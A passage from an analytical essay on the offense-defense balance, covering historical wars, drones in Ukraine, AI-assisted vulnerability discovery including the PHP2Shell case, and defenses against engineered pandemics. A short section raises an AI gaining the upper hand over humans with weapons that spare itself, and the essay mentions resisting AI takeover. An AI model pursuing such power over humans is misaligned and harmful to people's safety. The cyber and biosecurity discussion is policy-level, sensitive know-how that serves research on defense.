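Fearon also thinks the theory may have the direction wrong. A ruler can fight over a border province for years without much danger to the throne when defense is strong. But when offense is strong, losing a battle or two can bring an enemy army into the capital, so a cautious ruler might fight less often.

Fearon considers the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war. A wider range should make a settlement easier to find. Suppose two states are dividing a region, and each values a share x of it at √x, so each additional piece of territory matters less than the one before. Assume that when offense is strong, war gives the whole region to one side or the other with equal chances. The expected value of fighting is then 0.5, the same as the value of holding 25 percent of the region for certain. Both states therefore prefer any split between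 25–75 and 75–25 to war.

If defense is stronger, war has three equally likely outcomes: total victory, total defeat, and a stalemate that leaves each side with half. The expected value of fighting rises to about 0.57, as good as holding 32 percent for certain. Because war is now less risky, both sides would accept only splits between 32–68 and 68–32, a narrower range than before.

Fearon acknowledges that easier offense can also increase the reward for striking first, which narrows the range again. He compares two periods to see which effect is larger. Because weapons are so hard to rate, he judges the balance by the wars themselves. He takes long wars of attrition between roughly equal opponents as a sign of strong defense, and short, decisive wars as a sign of strong offense.

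| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Median length of a war involving a great power | 4 years | 0.8 years |
| Great powers' average battle deaths in such a war | 152,070 | 38,620 |

In the earlier period, improved fortresses made most campaigns a series of sieges. Frederick the Great complained that the most a prince could hope for was a small frontier town, or land that would not pay the interest on what the campaign had cost. Contrary to what the standard theory predicts, wars were frequent in this period, when they were slow and indecisive, and became rare after Napoleon, when they were quick.

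Fearon's explanation also fits what happened to the losers. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no great-power monarch lost the throne after a war. Of the governments that fought wars between 1815 and 1975, 18.8 percent were violently replaced during the war or within three years of its end. Among those that started a war and lost it, 44 percent were. States also seem to have become choosier about which wars they started. Great powers won slightly more than half of the wars they started before 1800, and 73.6 percent of those they started in the nineteenth century.

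This evidence offers only limited support, because the later period has just four wars between great powers and much else changed around 1815. The changes included the diplomatic system and the idea that a monarch had to answer to the people for a failed war, which Fearon makes part of his own explanation. Two other facts favor the standard theory. The great powers have not fought a major war against each other since nuclear weapons made conquering one of them nearly impossible. Also, 88 percent of wars between states since 1815 were between countries that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. This fits the theory because distance helps defenders, although neighbors also have more to quarrel about.

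Van Evera accepts the logic of Fearon's argument but replies that very few leaders in history have cited the strength of offense as a reason for caution. This is a fair challenge, but Fearon can answer with a puzzle from the standard theory's main example. If belief in strong offense makes war so likely, why did Europe's great powers, which supposedly held that belief in an extreme form from 1890, take 24 years to start fighting each other?

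### Why a middling balance might be worst

Bressler and colleagues study how well off states are, rather than how often they fight. In their model, two identical states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The states are best off when defense is very strong, less well off when offense is very strong, and worst off in between.

The left side of the U comes from the price of peace. In the simplest version of the model, a state prefers peace to attacking a peaceful neighbor as long as:

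(1 − a + v/2) / (1 − δ) ≥ (1 − a) + p × w / (1 − δ)

Each state has resources worth 1 in every period and spends a on arms. In peacetime, the two states split the issues in dispute, which are worth v. An attacker wins with probability p, and w measures the winner's gain per period, net of the costs of war. The loser gets nothing. The discount factor δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one. The left side of the formula is the value of staying at peace and paying for arms forever. The right side is the value of paying for arms once and then attacking.

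Suppose v is 0.4, w is 1.45 and δ is 0.9. If arms take up 20 percent of each state's resources, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above about 63 percent. If arms take up 40 percent, the threshold falls to about 51 percent. A war that removes the rival also removes the need for an army, so war becomes more tempting as arms take up more resources. As offense gets easier, states must arm more heavily to deter each other, which leaves them worse off even if nobody attacks, and eventually deterrence fails.

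The right side of the U comes from the kind of war that follows. Warring states spend the most on arms when attacker and defender are otherwise evenly matched, because an extra division is then most likely to decide the outcome. When offense is much stronger, they spend less, because attacking matters more than having a slightly bigger army. The war also takes fewer campaigns to decide, and afterward the winner has no rival left to arm against.

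Bressler and colleagues find examples in Japan and China. Japan's warlords fought each other for more than a century, until new technology and military organization made it possible to conquer and hold large territories. Unification led to the long peace of the Edo period. In China, the state of Qin conquered its remaining rivals in nine years. Van Evera uses the same Chinese wars to show the dangers of easy conquest. He counts the violence that led to unification, while Bressler and colleagues also count what came after.

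They urge caution about the result, since strong defense is still best in their model and leaders often expect a decisive war but get a long one. I would add that welfare here is an expected value for a state that could end up as either the winner or the loser. The recovery in welfare depends on one side eliminating the other.

 That is little comfort to anyone who expects to be on the losing side.

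These arguments are easier to reconcile if the balance does not cause war by itself. Blagden (2021) argues in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that states compete for many political reasons, and that the balance affects whether a state that already wants to get rid of a rival thinks it can do so with acceptable losses. On this view, we should not expect a general law linking easier offense to more war, because the effect depends on what each state wants.

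### Deaths in war since 1400

In 2023 Maxwell Tabarrok argued that the offense-defense balance rarely changes, so we should be slow to believe that AI will upset it. The main evidence is a graph of deaths in war per person since 1400. The rate varies widely but has no clear long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Tabarrok suggests this is because every attacker also has to defend. A state that invents a better way to attack can expect its rivals to copy it, so the state also has a strong reason to look for a defense.

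O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, agrees that people who worry about AI are often vague about the balance, but denies that deaths measure it. Strong offense may produce frequent, short wars and strong defense rarer, longer ones, so the death rate could stay the same while the balance changed completely. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled far less than 1 percent. By that measure the change has been enormous, though it reflects better administration and transport as well as better ways to attack.

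Well-known reversals also occurred within Tabarrok's period. In Van Evera's summary, cannon ended the protection that castles had given in the late Middle Ages, new kinds of fortification restored it in the seventeenth century, and Napoleon's mass armies bypassed the forts. Machine guns and trenches then stopped armies in 1914, and tanks later allowed them to advance again. If the death rate does not reflect these changes, it is probably a poor measure of them. Still, the reversals give Tabarrok's argument some support, since neither attackers nor defenders kept the advantage permanently.

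O'Keefe's most important reply is that a temporary advantage can be enough. Many societies have been conquered or wiped out, and it did not help them that their conquerors later had to defend themselves. An AI also might not need a defense against its own weapons. It does not breathe, for example, so it could use weapons that harm humans but not itself. This is a reason to doubt that a pattern from wars among humans would apply to AI, but it does not show that an AI could find such a weapon or use it successfully.

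O'Keefe also reads the graph differently, pointing out that it shows no wars before 1600 that killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, and several per century since. A commenter on the post suggested instead that wars may be no deadlier for the countries that fight them, but that modern wars involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War, for example, killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the people in the British Isles but barely affected the global rate.

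Finally, a graph of war deaths is a poor measure of how much harm one person can do. Someone with an automatic rifle or a truckload of explosives can kill far more people than someone with a sword could, and most such killings do not count as war. States might remain evenly matched while individuals became much more dangerous. Fears about engineered pandemics mostly concern individuals and small groups, so six centuries of wars between states are weak evidence against those fears.

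### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how hard it is to judge the balance between offense and defense even while a new weapon is in daily use. From the map, drones appear to favor defense. In October 2026, NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* described a front of more than 700 miles that had barely moved in four years. Drones, mines and artillery threaten anyone who moves in the belt of land on either side of it. Ukraine's defense minister, cited by the analysis site Re: Russia, says Russia loses about 200 soldiers for each square kilometer it gains. That figure comes from one of the belligerents, but Russia's advance is clearly slow.

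Andriy Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, agrees that drones have made it harder for armies to maneuver. He reports that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's forces and cause over 80 percent of Russian casualties. But he also describes attacks that look cheap compared with the defense against them. Russia has sent almost a thousand long-range drones in a single night to exhaust Ukraine's air defenses. When nineteen Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, intercepting them cost far more than the drones did. Drones therefore seem to favor defense in fights over ground but offense in strikes far behind the front.

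Even on the ground, whether attack or defense has the advantage depends on which side has the better drones at the time. In RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine holds edge over Russia in attack drones, official says* (2026), a Ukrainian official says an advantage in drones guided by fiber-optic cable partly explains the success of Russia's counteroffensive in the Kursk region. By April 2026, he says, Ukraine was using 1.3 strike drones for every Russian one. According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine gains advantage on battlefield thanks to drones*, the Institute for the Study of War thinks Ukraine's lead is probably helping it both stop Russian advances and counterattack. This may be the confusion Fearon warned about, in which people mistake one side's lead for a property of the weapon.

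It is also unclear how widely the lesson applies. Ukraine turned to drones partly because it lacked infantry and a large modern air force, and a war between better-equipped air forces might go differently. Zagorodnyuk thinks the lessons apply to NATO as well, but he also expects today's drones to be only an early stage. Larger numbers on both sides could change the balance again, as in the missile and swarm models.

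If observers can't easily say which side drones favor after years of fighting, we should be suspicious of anyone who is sure which side a future AI system will favor. That applies whether they claim that attackers will win or that defenders will adapt because they have before.

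## Cyberattacks and software repair

Many people in computer security are sure that attackers have the advantage, because a defender has to close every gap while an attacker needs only one. Withers (2025) starts from this premise in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and warns that AI could widen the attackers' lead. The same premise supports the argument that AI companies should keep their best hacking models away from the public, since better tools would mostly help attackers.

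### One gap or every step

Defenders have to secure every computer on a network because an attacker needs only one way in. Security specialists call this problem the defender's dilemma. If a company has 200 computers and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being vulnerable, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is about 87 percent.

But getting in is rarely an intruder's whole aim. To steal designs or stop a production line, an intruder usually has to explore the network, take over more machines and find the right one. The defender may need to notice only one of these steps, so the intruder has a dilemma too. If there are ten steps and the defender has a 10 percent chance of noticing each, the intruder finishes unnoticed only about 35 percent of the time. If both calculations apply to the same company and all these chances are independent, it faces about a 30 percent risk that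 an intruder will get in and finish unnoticed.

Detecting an intruder helps only if someone can respond in time. Withers thinks future AI systems could run an entire attack at machine speed, from studying the target to doing the damage. If a ten-minute attack triggers an alert at its third step but the security team takes an hour to read it, the attack will be over before the team can respond.

Repairing every flaw in a program won't stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen password. In the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

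Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) compares what a particular attacker and defender each stand to gain with what they have to spend, and rejects sweeping claims that either side has the advantage. Those costs depend mainly on each organization's skill at building and managing complex information technology, so two companies with the same software can face very different costs. Slayton argues that attackers have done well mostly because defenders manage their systems badly and because attackers often have simpler goals.

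Offense may cost more than defense when an attack aims to cause precise physical damage. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders. But both sides probably valued the stakes at about a hundred times what they spent, so the relative cost may have had little to do with the decision to attack.

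The war in Ukraine also suggests that breaking in is easier than achieving a military aim. Many experts expected a sweeping cyber offensive in 2022, but Withers writes that cyberattacks played a fairly modest role in Russia's invasion. Sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which makes them hard to coordinate with an army. Indiscriminate damage seems easier to cause. In 2017 the NotPetya malware hit Ukrainian businesses, then spread worldwide and did over $10 billion of damage. If AI can do the skilled work, precise attacks may get easier too.

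### From finding a flaw to being safe

To fix a software flaw, someone has to discover it, write a repair, and release it, and then everyone who runs the software has to install the repair. Defenders are protected from the flaw only after they install it. The model of flaw discovery in Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper covers the first step and assumes the rest.

AI has clearly sped up the discovery of bugs. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used it to find a bug that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and fixed the bug before release. Repair also seems to be getting faster. Martin reports that software makers issued patches at record rates in the months after June 2026.

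Installing a repair depends much more on the organization. A company has to know which of its machines run the software, check that the new version works with everything else, and find a time to restart them. AI can help with some of this, but it can't supply a repair for a version that the developers no longer support or make a manager approve an interruption.

Releasing a repair can also help attackers, because they can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw. People who install the repair at once are safer, but everyone else may be in more danger than before.

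The danger depends on how quickly attackers can use what they learn. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 estimate by Ablon and Bogart that turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. If attackers start on the day the repair is released and work at that pace, a company that installs it after two weeks has a week to spare. If AI cuts the three weeks to one day, the same company is exposed for 13 days. Murphy and Stone therefore argue that slow companies will have to repair their systems faster than today's best defenders do.

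One way to reduce the danger is to tell the largest operators about a flaw in secret and give them the repair before the public release, but this works only if nobody leaks the information before then.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its developers rushed out repairs for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a web server.

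The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) describes a two-month outside review of PHP's code in 2024, which concentrated on the most critical parts because its budget was limited. One of the two flaws dates back to that review, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The developers couldn't agree on a repair because they worried about breaking existing software, creating new ways to crash a server, or forcing changes on many outside extensions. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and the few people with the right expertise were busy, so the work stalled and restarted for months. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Foundation later called this "a structural failure."

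In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif found both flaws with the help of AI. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, writes that they worked through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to otherwise restricted cybersecurity models. OpenAI, the security company Wiz and others then confirmed the findings. Calif had also built working attacks, so everyone involved tried to keep the flaws secret until the repairs were ready. Events then moved quickly:

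- October 17: Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws, four days before the public knew of them, as Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports.
- October 20: The secret got out. An anonymous post appeared on the forum Hacker News, screenshots spread, and the security company watchTowr confirmed that the flaws were real. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong*, a member of PHP's security team, says the leaks made PHP bring the release forward by a day.
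- October 21: PHP released the repairs. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, largely as a precaution. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the repair, and how to tell that it was in place.
- October 22: Attack attempts were already in the millions, according to Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*.
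- October 26: A researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, which exist to attract and record attacks. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful attack on a real organization. The day before, the security firm Unit 42 had withdrawn a report linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.
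- October 28: The security company GreyNoise, in *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), had counted 209,276 attempts on its own sensors since October 21. Two had succeeded, both from the same address.
- December 3: In a postmortem, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted.

This case is somewhat encouraging for defenders because researchers using AI found the flaws in time to warn the people who could repair them. The flaws stayed secret for about two months before word leaked, and the plan was to get repairs to the largest web hosts before the public release. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits this with preventing many break-ins.

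*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI went further and said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That may be true, but the attempt on October 17 shows that someone outside the circle already knew enough to try. Whittaker thinks that person either stole the details or found the flaws independently. Theft would mean that secrecy had failed, while independent discovery would mean that the defenders' lead was short.

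The lack of a mass attack is also weak evidence that defense is winning, because these flaws were hard to exploit. The 35 break-ins succeeded on decoys deliberately set up to favor attackers. SC Media UK reports that the security firm Trail of Bits had built an attack that, according to its chief executive, works on ordinary servers under normal load. The firm did not release it, but if an attacker had built it first, there might have been a mass attack in October. Some real victims may also not have noticed or reported a break-in.

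Irei's question is hard to answer for a similar reason. If few attacks succeeded, the danger may have been small, or the shutdowns and rapid repairs may have worked. Either way, the emergency was disruptive, because the defenders themselves took the websites offline.

The longest delays came mostly after flaws were found. Developers knew about one flaw for two years without repairing it. The AI-assisted work in August added proof that an attacker could use it to take over a server. Installing the patches will also take a long time. Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and at the end of October Whittaker still considered millions of websites and servers at risk.

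Coordination was also a problem. The software company Chainguard released the repairs before the agreed date, and its chief executive justified this by citing reports of attacks. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Eric L. Barnes (2026) thinks those reports don't hold up and that the decision was wrong. An early repair protects one company's customers, but it can also point attackers to a flaw that everyone else still has.

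### Repairing a system without breaking it

PHP's developers hesitated because a repair might have broken other things. An experiment with AI agents found a similar difficulty on a much smaller scale. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between two teams of agents on a commercial training platform. Both teams received identical vulnerable machines. On each team, one agent tried to break into the other team's machine while a second agent protected its own. All of them used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and a match lasted 15 minutes. With two teams in each match, there were 46 chances to attack and 46 to defend:

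| Result | Number of teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Repaired a flaw and kept the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and also kept every intruder out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defense succeeded significantly more often than attack when repairs were allowed to interrupt the service, but not when the service had to keep running. If attack and defense were equally likely to succeed, a gap as large as the one between the first two rows would appear only about 2 percent of the time. But in more than half the cases where the defending agent repaired something, the service did not stay fully available, either because the repair itself interrupted it or because the agent broke something else, such as the settings for remote login.

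Balassone and colleagues present the study as a challenge to the claim that AI favors attackers. It shows that the answer depends on what counts as a successful defense, but not that the two sides are equal. The strictest measure favors the attackers, 28.3 percent to 15.2 percent, though with so few matches the difference could be chance. The measures also reward different things, since a team could repair one flaw and still be breached through another, or keep every intruder out because its opponent was incompetent. The most common result was a draw in which neither team captured anything.

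There are other reasons for caution. The lead authors work for Alias Robotics, the company behind the tool they tested, and much stronger models have come out since. More importantly, the defending agent had full control of its machine from the start. It did not have to find out which computers it was responsible for, get permission for changes or consider the effect on customers. The experiment therefore covers discovery and repair but leaves out most of what makes installing fixes slow.

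### Can defenders use AI as freely as attackers?

Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), centered his argument on the organizational problem in a September 2026 blog post, which Martin summarizes. Chismon borrowed a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are always technical and defenders' problems are always political.

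Chismon argues that an attack gives a clear signal of success. The intruder either gets in or doesn't, so an AI system can keep trying until something works. Defenders often have no such signal, since a quiet day may mean that the system is secure or that nobody has attacked it. Chismon also argues that a failed attack may do nothing, while a defensive mistake can do real damage. A bad firewall rule, for example, can shut down a business just as an attacker could. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down.

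Withers also argues that attackers who don't mind collateral damage can use AI that sometimes fails. Withers expects cost to become a problem too, because the most capable models need a lot of computing power and defenders may not be able to afford to use them on everything they own. If a thorough search costs $1,000 per program, a company with 500 programs would have to spend $500,000 to search them all, while an attacker could pick five promising ones and spend $5,000.

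This argument is strongest for software that only one company uses. Thousands of companies run the same popular programs, so one good search for flaws can help all of them. But someone still has to pay for the search. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, the PHP project has just one full-time employee.

Others expect defenders to end up with a lasting advantage. Mozilla thinks it can eventually find all the flaws in Firefox, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated search to favor defense in the long run. Murphy and Stone describe hopes that teams of AI agents could check all of a large company's code before anyone uses it, and that AI could make it practical to prove mathematically that ordinary software does what its specification requires, a method called formal verification.

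These hopes are a good answer to part of Chismon's argument. If developers fix a flaw before releasing a program, users don't have to install a repair. Looking for flaws in a copy of a program also gives a fairly clear signal, because the developer can check whether an attack still works after a change. Mistakes made in the copy don't interrupt anyone's business. Chismon's argument applies more to live systems, and Mozilla's to a program whose developers control the code, so they could both be right. But new tools will not remove the flaws in old programs that nobody maintains, and Whittaker expects that many of those flaws are still undiscovered.

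Chismon's claim that attackers lose little when they fail also has exceptions. A thief who tries thousands of companies can ignore most failures, but a single easily noticed mistake may expose the whole operation of a spy who wants to stay inside one ministry's network for years.

Chismon is writing about the present. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents are supposed to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Until such systems are reliable, Chismon recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarizing threat reports. The NCSC suggests judging other tasks by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those standards, an AI agent might reasonably update one office computer that it can easily restore, but not reconfigure a hospital's whole network.

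The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the dispute so far. Martin reports that by late September the record pace of repairs had not come with a comparable rise in cyberattacks, which counts against the idea that AI had already given attackers a large lead. But this evidence covers only a few months, and Martin gives no figures for either trend. The PHP counts are more exact, but they cover a single event and mostly measure attempted attacks.

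### Who gains if companies restrict their models?

If attackers are going to lead for several years, restricting the most capable models can limit how many people could mount a serious attack while defenders repair old software. But defenders have to use that time. PHP's developers knew of one flaw from 2024 and still had no repair for it in August 2026, though attackers apparently did not use it during those two years.

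If defenders are ahead, or would be with the right tools, the same restriction does harm by leaving flaws unrepaired. If nobody outside the AI companies had been able to use OpenAI's models, the first proof that the PHP flaw was dangerous might have come from an attacker. Patch the Planet was a compromise, since OpenAI kept the models from the general public but let selected defenders use them. This approach suits software like PHP, where a few developers can repair a program that millions of people use. It depends on choosing the right defenders and on their having enough staff to act on what they find.

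The answer may also differ between large and small firms. A large technology company benefits from access to a new model because it can run the model on its own code and fix what it finds. Many smaller firms would hardly use it. In the UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 40 percent of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and only 19 percent had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year. A business that has not taken these steps is unlikely to search its software for unknown flaws.

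For such a firm, Murphy and Stone's point about cheaper attacks matters more. Suppose an attack on a small manufacturer takes $20,000 of skilled work and has a 10 percent chance of bringing in $50,000. The expected revenue is $5,000, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, it becomes worthwhile even though the manufacturer's defenses haven't changed.

Wide access to capable models could help large firms that update quickly and hurt small ones that update slowly. Developers would find and repair more flaws, which would make the quick firms safer. But attackers would also learn from each repair about a flaw that remained in firms that had not installed it. A slow firm might be better off if access to the models were restricted, even if defenders as a whole were worse off.

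Size is only a rough guide, however, because some small firms have someone else install their repairs. A shop whose website runs on a large hosting service may have been safe before its owner heard of PHP2Shell, while a bigger company with an old server in its own building had to find and update it. Murphy and Stone point out that customers of companies such as Apple and Google already get some protection this way, but that many also run their own software, which they have to maintain themselves.

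## Engineered pandemics

Vaccines take a long time to deploy, and the pathogen keeps replicating while people wait. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that for this reason "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology."

If biology favors the attacker, there is a strong case for keeping dangerous knowledge, made-to-order DNA and the most capable AI models away from most people. That premise is well supported when the defense relies on vaccines and drugs, but much weaker when it relies on masks, clean air and other measures that work without anyone knowing which pathogen is spreading.

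### Why biology might favor the attacker

Besides the speed of microbes, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives two reasons why attackers have the advantage in biology. Repairing life takes deeper understanding than damaging it, partly because a medicine, unlike a weapon, has to be safe. Defenders also have to prepare for every kind of attack, as they do in cybersecurity. On this view, AI will help both sides, but attackers will still succeed before defenders are ready.

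The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a RAND study, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (Aveggio et al., 2025), which found that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The study identifies five asymmetries, which Turner (2025) summarizes in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. Four favor attackers: pathogens spread faster than vaccines, attacks cost less than defenses, there are many possible threats, and attackers can keep trying after they fail. The fifth favors defenders, who have more money, better laboratories and no need to hide. Turner warns that this advantage could erode as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI improves.

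A list like this doesn't show how large each advantage is, so the side with four advantages isn't necessarily ahead of the side with one. The point about failure also seems overstated. Defenders can miss a pathogen and still contain the outbreak, and attackers who fail may go to prison before they can try again.

### What follows for knowledge, DNA and AI models

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the most developed case for control. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) said that nobody was known to have a credible pandemic weapon, but that thousands of people might soon be able to get one. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt 2022) estimates that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates already have the necessary laboratory skills. In his view, they lack only knowledge of a virus that would cause a new pandemic, and well-meaning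 researchers could give it to all of them at once by publishing it.

Esvelt therefore proposes a treaty against research that identifies such viruses, modeled on nuclear test bans, and wants laboratories to carry insurance against catastrophic accidents and misuse. He also wants every company that makes custom DNA to screen its orders and customers, which he estimates would cut unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. If a hundredfold cut applied evenly to his 30,000 people, 300 would still have access. Esvelt presents these controls as a way to gain time while governments build better defenses.

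Some arguments about AI risk assume that biological threats are easier to develop than defenses against them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) holds that cures would lag behind new threats, and concludes that technologies that could cause catastrophes and favor offense should not spread widely. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* similarly concludes that the spread of models capable in biotechnology may be an unacceptable risk. It adds that defenders can't always count on having a better model than the attacker, since progress in a field may reach a ceiling and let everyone else catch up.

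Restricting the data and tools that could be used to engineer a pandemic also hinders people who use them to cure diseases. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a compromise in which only legitimate scientists would keep access to the data most open to misuse. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so the restrictions would mainly affect universities and research institutes, which normally share theirs.

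### Two kinds of defense

Vaccines and drugs target a particular pathogen or family of pathogens, so scientists can't do much of the work of developing them until they have identified the pathogen. Esvelt wants governments to stockpile broader vaccines and antivirals, but he thinks a capable attacker could design a pathogen to evade any that are publicly known. *The Four Pillars*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point, citing the Soviet weapons program, which worked on pathogens that would defeat existing treatments.

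Barriers stop a pathogen before it infects anyone. They include masks, filtered air and germicidal light. An attacker may have thousands of pathogens to choose from, but each has to get into a human body, and there are only a few ways in. *The Four Pillars* regards breathing as the hardest route to protect, since rich countries have largely dealt with diseases that spread through water. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a defender has a realistic chance of covering every attack vector. (Vitalik Buterin also counts on such barriers in arguing that humanity could resist an AI takeover.)

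The RAND asymmetries look quite different for the two kinds of defense:

| Asymmetry | Vaccines and drugs | Barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Most of the work starts after the pathogen appears | People can install or stockpile them beforehand |
| Cost | A new pathogen may require billions of new doses | The same equipment works against many pathogens |
| Number of threats | More than 1,500 known human pathogens, plus any new variants | A few routes into the body |
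| Tolerance for failure | A vaccine that doesn't match the pathogen may do nothing | Several leaky barriers can together stop an outbreak |
| Money, laboratories and openness | Favor the defender | Favor the defender |

### A vaccine in 100 days

After COVID-19, the United States and the G7 set a goal of having a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new pandemic virus. If cases double every 3 days, they double about 33 times in 100 days. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, a single case could in theory grow to infect everyone on Earth before the first dose is ready.

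No outbreak would keep up that pace to the end, because it would run short of people to infect and frightened people would stay at home. But the 100 days start when scientists sequence the virus, and by then there may be many cases. If there are already 10,000, reaching 8 billion at that pace takes fewer than 20 doublings, or about 59 days.

Esvelt's real example is the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus. By his figures, 100 days after scientists in South Africa sequenced it in November 2021, it had infected a quarter of people in the United States and as much as half of those in Europe. People would probably take more care with a deadlier disease, which might slow it, but an attacker could start outbreaks in several places at once.

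Faster vaccine design would not solve the problem of engineered pandemics. Esvelt notes that scientists can already design a vaccine of the newest type within 24 hours of sequencing a virus. The rest of the delay comes from testing, approval, manufacturing and distribution. If AI cut the design stage to a minute, the vaccine would arrive at most a day sooner.

Slowing the spread would help much more. If other measures stretched the doubling time from 3 days to 30, an outbreak of 10,000 cases would grow only about tenfold in 100 days, to 100,000, and the vaccine would arrive in time for nearly everyone. A 100-day vaccine is therefore well worth having, but other measures have to slow the outbreak until it is ready.

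### Stopping an outbreak without a cure

Suppose each case infects 6 others. Masks cut the spread by 60 percent, and cleaner air cuts it by 70 percent. If the two work independently, the number of people each case infects is:

6 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.72

The outbreak now shrinks. A thousand cases lead to 720, then about 518, and the total levels off at around 3,600, including the original thousand. Neither measure alone could shrink the outbreak, because each case would infect 2.4 others with only masks and 1.8 with only cleaner air. The effects multiply, as they do in Lohn's model of layered computer defenses.

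The margin is thin, though. If the measures cut spread by 50 and 60 percent instead, each case infects 1.2 others and the outbreak grows. For a disease in which each case would otherwise infect 15 people, the original two measures reduce that number only to 1.8, so the outbreak still grows.

It also matters whether barriers fail independently. Masks and air filters may both work well in offices and shops but do nothing at home, where people take their masks off. If each case would infect six people without barriers, and a quarter of the spread happens at home, each case still infects 1.5 people there, and no improvement elsewhere can stop the outbreak. A plan based on barriers therefore has to cover homes, or at least include a way to separate the sick from their families.

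The percentages in this example are assumptions. When Esvelt wrote in 2022, nobody had tested how much germicidal light reduces the spread of disease among people in ordinary buildings. He proposed switching lamps on at randomly chosen sites to find out.

### What the history of attacks shows

Biological attacks have been rarer than one would expect if biology strongly favored the attacker. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Steph Batalis of Georgetown University, who counts fewer than a couple of dozen in history. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The United States trains nearly 10,000 people a year to doctoral level in biology and medicine, and almost none of them have attempted an attack. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no noticeable rise in attacks.

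The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the main example of a group that had both the will to make biological weapons and some expertise. A graduate-trained virologist started its program in 1990 and worked for the cult until his arrest in 1995. The program never caused a mass-casualty attack. The cult killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but with a nerve gas, which can't spread from person to person. Aum's failure suggests that money, training and several years weren't enough to carry out a mass-casualty biological attack at the time.

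States have had far more resources, and the Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons program. But a state that wants to win a war has little use for a disease that would spread back to its own people. Esvelt thinks pandemic weapons are strategically useless to powerful nations for this reason, and he doubts that many, if any, are working on them. The absence of a man-made pandemic in war is therefore better evidence of what states want than of what they could do.

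For small groups, the record supports both explanations, because few people have tried and those who did found it hard. The sample is too small to show much about the chance of future success. If 20 serious attempts to start a pandemic had all failed, the success rate could still be as high as about 14 percent per attempt, at the 95 percent confidence level. There have been fewer than 20, since many of the known attacks used agents that don't spread between people. Batalis similarly concludes that we can't tell whether a lack of knowledge is what has been stopping people.

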